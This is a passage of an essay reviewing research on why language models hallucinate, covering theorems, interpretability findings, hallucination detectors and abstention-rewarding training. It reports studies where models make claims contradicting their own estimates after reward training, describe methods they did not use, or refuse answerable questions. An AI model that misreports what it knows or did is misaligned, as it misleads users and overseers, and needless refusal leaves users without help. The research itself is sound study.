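Miao and Kearns then trained four small transformer models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some of the examples. With the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

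The results differed for the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repetition at the end of training increased their hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. Miscalibration can therefore reduce or increase hallucination, depending on the model and the timing of the repetition.

These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but much weaker evidence about how many of a current chatbot's errors it explains, since the models were tiny by today's standards and the facts were all of one simple kind. The test was also not entirely independent, because Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

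### Why abstaining models escape

In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Their example is a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. This system never hallucinates, but it imitates human writing poorly, so it has a large δ. Post-training can move a model in this direction because it no longer rewards the model only for matching text.

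"Calibration" has two meanings here. In the theorem's δ, it means that the model gives groups of texts the same probability as the source does. In the rest of the debate, it means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The database system is badly calibrated in the first sense, but it is right whenever it is confident. So it is consistent to say that base models calibrated in the first sense must hallucinate and that better calibration in the second sense would reduce hallucination.

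To avoid falsehoods, a model must give up calibration in the sense of δ, but that is not sufficient. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training text will almost certainly give some to false ones. If it spreads that probability widely, most of it goes to falsehoods, because few of the possible statements are true. If it concentrates the probability on one statement, that statement is probably false. The birthday table shows both cases, in the two models that name a date without having learnt it.

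The result depends on Das and Srivastava's strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training text. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learnt to add can be right about sums it has never seen. The calculator in the database system also gets such sums right. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements.

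### A proof about all computable models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader claim that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training. Their proof uses computable functions, which are functions a computer program can carry out, rather than statistics. They treat a model as one such function, from questions to answers, and the truth as another, with exactly one correct answer to each question. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

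The proof starts with a numbered list of models, counting each stage of training separately, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then constructs a hypothetical truth in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all models up to that number, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. Georg Cantor used this method, called diagonalisation, in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

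For any model, Xu and colleagues' proof constructs some possible set of correct answers that the model gets wrong, but it doesn't follow that the model gets real birthdays or court cases wrong. They also give real problems that are too hard for existing models, such as listing every string of a given length, where the number of steps grows exponentially with the length. But few of the hallucinations people complain about involve such problems.

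The definition also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer unless it is the correct one. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model can refuse any number of questions, and that one that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem does not apply to models that can consult databases or other outside knowledge. If human thought is computable, the same proof applies to people, so a critic can't use it to show that models lack something people have.

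Some later work repeats the claim without these limits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, describes hallucination as inevitable for any learning system that deals with open-ended subjects.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give the best reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the proof but point out that infinitely many questions can, even taken together, be extremely unlikely to come up. Suppose the most common question makes up half of all use, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but users would see an error only about once in a million questions.

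Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like, whatever the correct answers are. But their proof uses an algorithm that memorises the answer to every question up to a certain length, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with that length. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. They don't recommend the algorithm for practical use. They use it to show that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the model's training data or algorithm, not the limit established by the diagonal proof.

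### Breadth and validity

Other results concern the range of things a model can say. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals its sentences one by one. A "language" here is a set of strings, which could be the set of all true statements. The player never sees an incorrect sentence or learns whether its own are correct. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown earlier that the player usually can't identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the player can still always reach a point after which every new sentence it produces is valid.

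The player guesses cautiously. Suppose the list has two languages, one with all strings and one with only strings of even length, and every string so far has had even length. The player can't tell which language is the right one, but any new string of even length is valid in both. However, if the language does include strings of odd length, the player won't produce any until it has seen one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm has the same weakness. It produces some invalid strings early on, and later it may keep to an ever narrower part of the language.

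A model that only ever outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it isn't useful. Earlier work left open whether a model can cover a whole language and still avoid invalid strings. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that, for most lists of languages, a large class of models, including those that predict the next word, can't do both.

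The trade-off is real, but the theorem defines both sides of it strictly. Breadth means that the model can produce every valid string it has not yet seen, and a single invalid string counts as a failure however rarely the model produces it. The theorem therefore gives no minimum hallucination rate for a model that leaves out some valid strings. A useful assistant doesn't have to be able to state every truth, and people can tolerate very rare errors.

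Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that a learner can achieve both breadth and validity in the long run, for any countable collection of languages, if it is shown invalid strings labelled as such. Pretraining provides no such labels, but feedback during post-training does. This supports the view that base models hallucinate partly because their training lacks labelled errors. The proof doesn't establish how much feedback a real model would need.

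### What follows for premise 2

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues gives premise 2 less support than it first seems to. It traces a base model's errors to a failure to separate valid texts from invalid ones, which is close to what the critics say. But with Mia's birthday, this failure occurs because the date is missing from the training text, and a careful human who had read the same text couldn't pick out the right date either.

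Premise 2 is about whether the model can detect that the date is missing. In this example its probabilities do contain that information, because it gives each possible date for Mia a probability of 1/365 but would give a probability close to 1 to a date it had learnt. The falsehood appears when the software picks one of the 365 dates and prints it as a plain statement.

The lookup algorithm is an even clearer case because it has a complete list of the facts it has learnt and handles all other questions differently, so it separates memory from invention perfectly. It still states false birthdays about 20% of the time, because its task is to match the source. A system's confident falsehoods alone therefore don't show that it lacks the capacity in premise 2.

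That removes one argument for premise 2, but the premise could still be true. The theorem treats a model as a set of probabilities, and real models may be much worse than the lookup algorithm at separating what they have learnt from what they haven't. Invented references are the best reason to suspect this, since the training text contained many real ones.

A critic can accept all this and reply that a general intelligence shouldn't learn this way. Someone who has read a thousand obituaries doesn't feel obliged to supply a stranger's date of birth. The theorem covers any system fitted closely to a finite sample of text, which the critic takes as a reason to abandon the method. Das and Srivastava also give some support, at least for facts that follow no pattern, to Marcus's claim that models generalise and fabricate by the same process.

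The reply is convincing for base models but less so for chatbots, because developers also train chatbots with feedback, and the theorem doesn't show that a model trained this way must hallucinate. The reply also fits poorly with Marcus's own remedy, a system in which facts are "first-class citizens". The lookup algorithm already stores its facts that way, and it still hallucinates as much as the bound requires. The system makes up unknown birthdays because it is asked to imitate text, so a better store of facts would not help unless the task changed too. A better store might help a great deal with invented references, and Marcus may well be right about those.

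## Whether models can tell what they know from what they invent

A student who bluffs and a patient who confabulates can give identical answers, so reading a model's answers can't settle premise 2. But researchers can also record the numbers a model computes while it answers, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes.

### Bullshit, guessing or confabulation

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT. According to *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the three distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's motives, from "soft" bullshit, which is indifference without a hidden agenda. They argue that a chatbot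 produces at least the soft kind, because either it has no intentions, and therefore no intention to tell the truth, or its intentions are those of a system designed to produce convincing text.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks models are guessing. A pupil who doesn't know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico could write "John Smith", which has perhaps a one in 10,000 chance of being right, and there is no penalty if it's wrong. Most pupils would be too embarrassed to do this, but Alexander writes that models have no shame and that their training rewards even very unlikely guesses that turn out to be right. He thinks the model gives its best answer while knowing it's probably wrong.

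If models confabulate, they don't detect when they lack knowledge, and they produce invented answers in the same way as remembered ones. Researchers should therefore find different things inside a model depending on which of the three diagnoses is correct.

| Diagnosis | Does the model's internal state differ when it invents? | Does its answer depend on its own estimate of the truth? |
|---|---|---|
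| Guessing | Yes | Yes, but it doesn't report its doubt |
| Confabulation | No | Yes, but the estimate is mistaken |
| Bullshit | Possibly | No |

The argument for soft bullshit is harder to test than it appears in the table. It depends on what developers designed the model to do, so no measurement of the model's internal state could refute it. It applies equally to a chatbot's true and false statements. It may be correct, but a system can be indifferent to truth and still have the capacity denied in premise 2.

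Alexander also reports that features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates. If this were typical, it would be strong evidence against confabulation. The studies below found only features for unfamiliar names and unanswerable questions, which a model could have without deceiving anyone.

### Asking the same question ten times

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) calls a model's ability to recognise what it knows and doesn't know "self-knowledge". The early work it cites includes a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, who had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was true. The paper's title, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, states their conclusion.

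In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature*, called semantic entropy, that doesn't require the model to assess itself. It measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning across repeated attempts at the same question.

Suppose we ask a model ten times where a little-known poet was born. A second model then groups the replies by meaning, and puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other. "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" therefore count as the same answer. Say four replies mean Leeds, three mean York, two mean Hull and one means Bath. For each group, we multiply its share of the replies by the base-2 logarithm of one over that share, and then add up the results:

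0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.85 bits

If all ten replies meant Leeds, the entropy would be 0. If they named ten different cities, it would be 3.32, the maximum for ten replies. A score of 1.85 means the model is probably making up the birthplace. The replies are grouped by meaning because a model can phrase the same answer in ten ways, and comparing only the wording would make a consistent answer look uncertain.

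The method has an obvious blind spot, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of 0.

Semantic entropy also leaves open whether a model can detect its own uncertainty while producing a single answer. It shows that the model's probabilities contain information about its ignorance, as they did for Mia's birthday, but an observer has to collect ten answers to see it.

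### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a mechanism of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete facts about them. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

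They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones, across all four categories. The main feature for unknown names responded to Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. It also responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", each of which differs from a famous title by one word. The team also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the features for unknown names were more active on these too.

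Ferrando and colleagues also changed the features to test whether they affect the model's answers or only correlate with what it knows. They asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of them, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous player. When they removed the feature from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

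The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also roughly twice the size of the model's existing activity at that point, so they show what the features can do more clearly than how much they normally do.

The most important result for premise 2 is that the features control refusals in the chat model, even though the autoencoders that found them were fitted to the base model. This suggests that pretraining had already produced a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names, and that post-training taught the model to act on it. A base model can therefore contain the information that a name is unfamiliar and still state an invented birthday for that person as fact.

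Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that would predict errors before the model answered. Researchers usually judge such detectors by their AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The best feature in a small Gemma chat model scored 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The feature is clearly related to not knowing, but it would rank more than a quarter of pairs of right and wrong answers the wrong way round.

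### A refusal that familiar names suppress

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how features influence one another as the model produces an answer, and found that it declines to answer by default. One group of features leads the model to respond that it lacks the information, and this group is active unless something suppresses it.

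If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for a familiar name suppress Claude's usual refusal to answer, and it says "basketball". Claude doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so it declines to answer the same question about him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude consistently said that Batkin plays chess.

This can also go wrong without any interference, when Claude has learned a person's name but little else about them. In one test, the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. When asked for a paper by a less famous researcher, it declined without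 any intervention.

The Karpathy error suggests an explanation for invented references, which the theorem of Kalai and colleagues didn't account for. A model may recognise an author or a subject well enough to suppress its refusal to answer, without having learnt the list of publications, and so produce a plausible title instead. This is a single case, though, and the paper Claude named was real. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours.

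No single diagnosis fits Claude's behaviour here. It detected the gap in its knowledge about Batkin and abstained, but with Karpathy its mechanism for detecting gaps responded to how familiar the person was and missed that the particular answer was absent. This second failure is confabulation, which is also Anthropic's word for what follows such a misfire.

### Why a model answers an unanswerable question

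Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied cases in which a model shows signs of detecting a problem but answers anyway. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The unanswerable questions included some with no definitive answer, some about passages that don't contain the answer, and some that depend on a document that wasn't supplied.

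Before a model produces its first word, it scores every word it could use. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. For one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B was +3.25, and the model answered. The sign of the margin matched what the models did 97.6% of the time.

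The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find out which parts of a model produce the margin, the team attached an adjustable dial to each component and set the dials so that the margin separated the two kinds of question as well as possible. They then applied pressure to turn all the dials up in one run and down in another. They classed components that stayed off despite the upward pressure as promoting abstention, and those that stayed on despite the downward pressure as promoting an answer. Together, these two groups made up only 5.2% of the components in the median model.

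The components that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers, so the preference for answering builds up before most of the abstention components take effect. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold made the models answer about a third fewer unanswerable questions, but it also raised the share of answerable questions they refused from 32% to 41.5%. Even amplifying these components a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering some unanswerable questions.

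Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models' failure is one of control, not knowledge. Their best evidence is a small classifier that uses only the activity of these components. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins, and it cut mistaken refusals from 32% to 13%. It also beat the models' margins on two datasets it hadn't seen. The models therefore contained information about when to answer that their own output did not fully reflect.

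This is convincing up to a point, but "control" makes the problem sound simpler than it is. The models refused nearly a third of the questions they could have answered, so answering too readily was not their only fault. A noisy signal would cause both wrong refusals and wrong answers, and even the classifier, trained on labelled examples, was wrong on about one question in five.

The study also covers only questions that have no answer, or none in the supplied text. Nguyen and colleagues didn't examine errors on questions that do have one, such as when a model invents a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation. Their results for semantic entropy show how much the type of question matters. The method's AUROC averaged only 0.53 on their datasets, perhaps because a model can give the same baseless answer every time.

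### Signals of recall are not signals of truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) presents the most serious evidence against the optimistic reading. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that a model's internal state shows whether it is recalling something about the subject, which is different from whether its answer is true.

Their example is Barack Obama. A model that has often seen "Obama" near "Chicago" can correctly say that he studied there, but the same association can lead it to say falsely that he was born there. By contrast, if a model knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland, it has no association to draw on.

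Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They classed the error as "associated", like the Chicago one, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated", like the Portland one, if it wasn't. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

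They then trained detectors to distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the end of the sentence | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

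All four methods detect Portland-type errors well. For Chicago-type errors, the answer's probability doesn't help detect them, and even the best method is mediocre. Results for Mistral were similar, with the internal-state method scoring 0.63 on Chicago-type errors and 0.92 on Portland-type errors. Methods that compare repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, also struggled with associated errors like the Chicago one.

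The study's design produces part of this contrast. Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how strongly they depended on the subject's name, so a detector that can pick up this dependence was bound to catch one group more easily. They acknowledge this for the measurements of attention. They also disrupted parts of the computation that they hadn't used for the sorting, and associated errors again looked much like correct answers.

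Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers. They accounted for 14% of all answers about the most famous subjects and 1% of those about the most obscure. People often ask about famous subjects, so the share of associated errors among wrong answers could be higher than 16% in everyday use. But even for the most famous subjects, unassociated errors, the kind that is easy to detect, made up 34% of all answers and were more than twice as common as associated ones.

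The Chicago error may not count as invention. The model has a real association but attaches it to the wrong relation, which is closer to misremembering. The study therefore undermines the idea that models have an internal marker for truth, but it gives much less reason to doubt that they can tell whether they are recalling something or have nothing to recall.

### Detectors that work on someone else's answers

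A probe is usually a simple classifier that researchers train to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. If the probe predicts well, the activity contains information that helps identify right answers, but that information may not be about truth.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested probes on datasets they had not been trained on. Their performance fell to near chance, even when both datasets were similar question-answering tasks, and the more elaborate methods did no better than simple ones. The paper attributes this to probes learning the peculiarities of a dataset. For example, if most of the wrong answers in a dataset are about films, a probe could score well by detecting answers about films.

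Later results are more encouraging. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports scores of 0.84 to 0.94 when its probes were moved to a different question-answering dataset, though the original cut-off for flagging an answer did not suit the new data. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier also transferred. Still, only some probes transfer, so a good score on a single dataset is weak evidence that a model can distinguish truth from falsehood in general.

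A probe can detect hallucinations without looking inside the model that gave the answer. *Grounding Probes* had a second model read the first model's output and detected hallucinations from the second model's internal state. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model could also spot invented content from other models, and concluded that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that models share. In tests on trivia questions with Qwen and Gemma models, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that the size of the model doing the detecting mattered more than whether it had written the answer.

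Being able to spot made-up answers from the text alone helps anyone building a hallucination detector, but it weakens the case that models know when they are inventing. If I can tell from reading your answer that you made it up, that doesn't show that you noticed. A probe on a model's own activity may work the same way, by picking up implausibility that any broadly trained model could detect in the sentence. Much of the evidence in *Grounding Probes* also concerns answers based on supplied documents, where a reader can check the answer against the document.

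This objection doesn't apply to the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues and by Anthropic. In those experiments, changing features inside the answering model changed whether it answered or abstained, which an outside reader's ability to spot errors couldn't explain. The PEP results are also compatible with some self-knowledge, since patterns specific to the answering model did help with detection.

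Even if a model's internal states differ between what it knows and what it invents, that doesn't mean the model notices the difference. Brain-imaging studies have found differences in brain activity between true and false memories even when people report both as true.

### When claims come loose from beliefs

If models bullshit, a good estimate of the truth won't make them honest. Liang and colleagues measure this with a Bullshit Index, which compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe. To estimate the belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question about the same matter and record the probability it gives to "true". The index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's yes-or-no claims.

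Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% to four statements. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the 90% and 10% statements and denies the other two, the correlation is zero and the index is 1. A systematic liar, who asserts the two unlikely statements and denies the likely ones, also gets 0.01, because lying depends on one's beliefs as much as honesty does.

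The main experiment took place in a simulated shop. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the model had private information that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked it, or that its status was unknown. Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for satisfying the user. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

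| What the model was told | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Its status is unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature is absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before this training, the model correctly said that the status was unknown in 62% of the unknown cases, and afterwards in fewer than 10%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues found that the model's estimates of the truth had not deteriorated in the same way. They wrote that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

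This is the clearest demonstration that a model can have information about its own ignorance and assert the opposite. But it gives little support to premise 2, because a reward for pleasing the user caused the behavior, and premise 2 is supposed to hold even when rewards are not the cause. The models were small, and the training was much more single-minded than a developer would normally choose. The models' "beliefs" are only their answers to a differently worded question.

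Models can also give false accounts of themselves without any such training. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given name, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. It had features that separated known from unknown names, but strengthening them shifted its reply only slightly. Asking a model whether it knows something is therefore a poor way to learn what its internal state contains. This makes deBoer's exchanges with ChatGPT even harder to interpret, because the model's apologies and assurances may have had little connection with whatever internal signal it had about what it knew.

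Anthropic found similar mismatches in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. In another test, they asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, and it claimed to have done a calculation, but they could find no trace of one. Anthropic calls this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The addition example looks more like confabulation, because Claude gave a standard explanation from human writing and nothing suggests that it had access to its real method.

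### Which capacity premise 2 needs

Premise 2 concerns whether a model has a signal of its own uncertainty. A model may have this signal without using it, and may use it without caring about truth. If a model has the signal but was trained in a way that discourages using it, the model doesn't lack the capacity to tell what it knows from what it invents, and developers can try to change the training.

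A model could tell what it knows from what it invents without caring about truth, just as a smoke alarm can tell smoke from clean air without caring about fires. Hicks, Humphries and Slater may be right that chatbots don't care whether what they say is true, and none of these experiments shows that they care. But premise 2 neither requires indifference to truth nor follows from it.

Strong evidence indicates that models have a signal for unfamiliar subjects and that it affects whether they answer. Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that models have no way to tell remembered facts from invented ones. The signal is much less reliable when the subject is familiar but the particular fact is missing or confused with another.

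Most of the models in these studies are small, and the largest in which Nguyen and colleagues traced the circuit has 35 billion weights. Results on AA-Omniscience give indirect evidence about a current leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon. It gave 59 correct answers and 5 false ones per 100 questions and declined to answer nearly all the rest, so it was right 92% of the time when it answered. If it had chosen at random which questions to skip, it should have been able to answer over 90% of all the questions correctly. That is very hard to believe, because no other model gets more than 68% right. Gemini must have some way of distinguishing the questions it is likely to get wrong, although it could be relying on how obscure they look.

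Marcus's wording suggests a stricter reading of premise 2, on which a model must distinguish true statements from false ones. A critic could defend that version with Cheang and colleagues' results, since false associations looked much like true ones inside the models they tested. But someone who sincerely misremembers where Obama was born also has no internal sign that the memory is false. The stricter reading therefore makes premise 3 much harder to defend, because general intelligence would then require something that people also lack.

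The critic has a stronger case with errors like the one about Karpathy. Most people who have heard of a researcher but never read any of their papers would realise that they couldn't name one. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised the name, and that was enough to trigger an answer. This is a weakness in metacognition, and neither a missing fact nor a reward for guessing fully explains it, because the same model declined to answer when the name was less familiar. The error suggests that models monitor their knowledge of a subject better than their knowledge of particular facts about it, which is a narrower premise than the critic's.

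## Training models to say they do not know

Premise 4 is that neither training nor retrieval can supply the ability to tell truth from invention. If training can make refusals like Claude 3.5 Haiku's more reliable, that counts against the premise. Researchers can test the part about training directly by changing the reward and counting how often the model still presents guesses as fact.

### Why guessing pays

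On a test that scores only accuracy, abstaining earns no points, so even a guess with a one in a thousand chance of being right has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response when answers are graded only as right or wrong, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

They also examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software engineering) and Humanity's Last Exam. Only WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests out of ten, gave any credit for "I don't know". Even there, that reply would probably get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

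A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and the model's best answer has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1970. It sets the threshold for answering at 50% when *L* = 1, 75% when *L* = 3 and 90% when *L* = 9. On average, an answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore earns 0.6 points when *L* = 1 and 0.2 when *L* = 3, but loses one point when *L* = 9. A test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving *L*/(1 + *L*) points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering earns more on average only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

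No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question itself so that the model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to see how scoring affects the case for reducing hallucination. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its responses after a simple check, in which the model answered each question twice and judged whether the two answers agreed. It submitted the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

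The next table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
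| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 7 right ones. Most users would welcome that, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see it fall from 49% to 42% and might reject the check. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the check raises GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 points per 100 questions.

When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds because it came from a different procedure. Abstaining can't help when wrong answers aren't penalized, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers.

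Stating the rule also changed the answers models gave without the check. At a one-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The models nearly always abstained more as the threshold went up, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. At a three-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, but a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

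A smaller comparison in the same paper gives better evidence of whether models can tell which questions they are likely to get wrong. With no scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. When told to make its best guess because there was no penalty for errors, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on only 1.5%. It attempted about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right. If it did equally well both times on the questions it had first chosen to answer, it was right on about 43% of those and only 9% of the ones it had first skipped. The model had therefore been fairly good at choosing which questions to skip, but a one-sentence instruction was enough to make it guess at nearly all of them.

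### Confidence that models don't act on

Other tests found models less responsive to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for wrong answers step by step and found that models kept answering, which pushed their scores on hard benchmarks well below zero. Their stated confidence hardly changed, so the models were failing to act on estimates that had not got worse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews such tests and reports that results improved when software applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards, instead of leaving the decision to the models.

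The same review describes an experiment where leading models refused more often as penalties grew, but not in the way that would maximise their score. Their choices improved when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. In another experiment, models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. A test-taker following the threshold formula would treat the two alike, so these models were not using that formula.

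### How to measure calibration

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, and gives another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gap is 15 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 9 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.09.

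A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal on a plot of confidence against the share of right answers. In OpenAI's 2023 plots, GPT-4 strayed from the diagonal only after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. But these plots cover one old model and one kind of reward, and later experiments show that calibration depends heavily on the choice of reward.

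Calibration error is also a poor measure of hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues explain. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer also has none, although its confidence doesn't help us decide which answers to trust. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here it is the chance that a model gives a right answer more confidence than a wrong one.

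### Rewarding "I don't know"

The most direct remedy is to include abstention in the training reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a reward *r* for "I don't know". If an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which is better than abstaining only when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. They trained the models on about 8,000 medical entrance exam questions, each with four options plus "I don't know", and tested them on about 100 others.

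| Reward *r* | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
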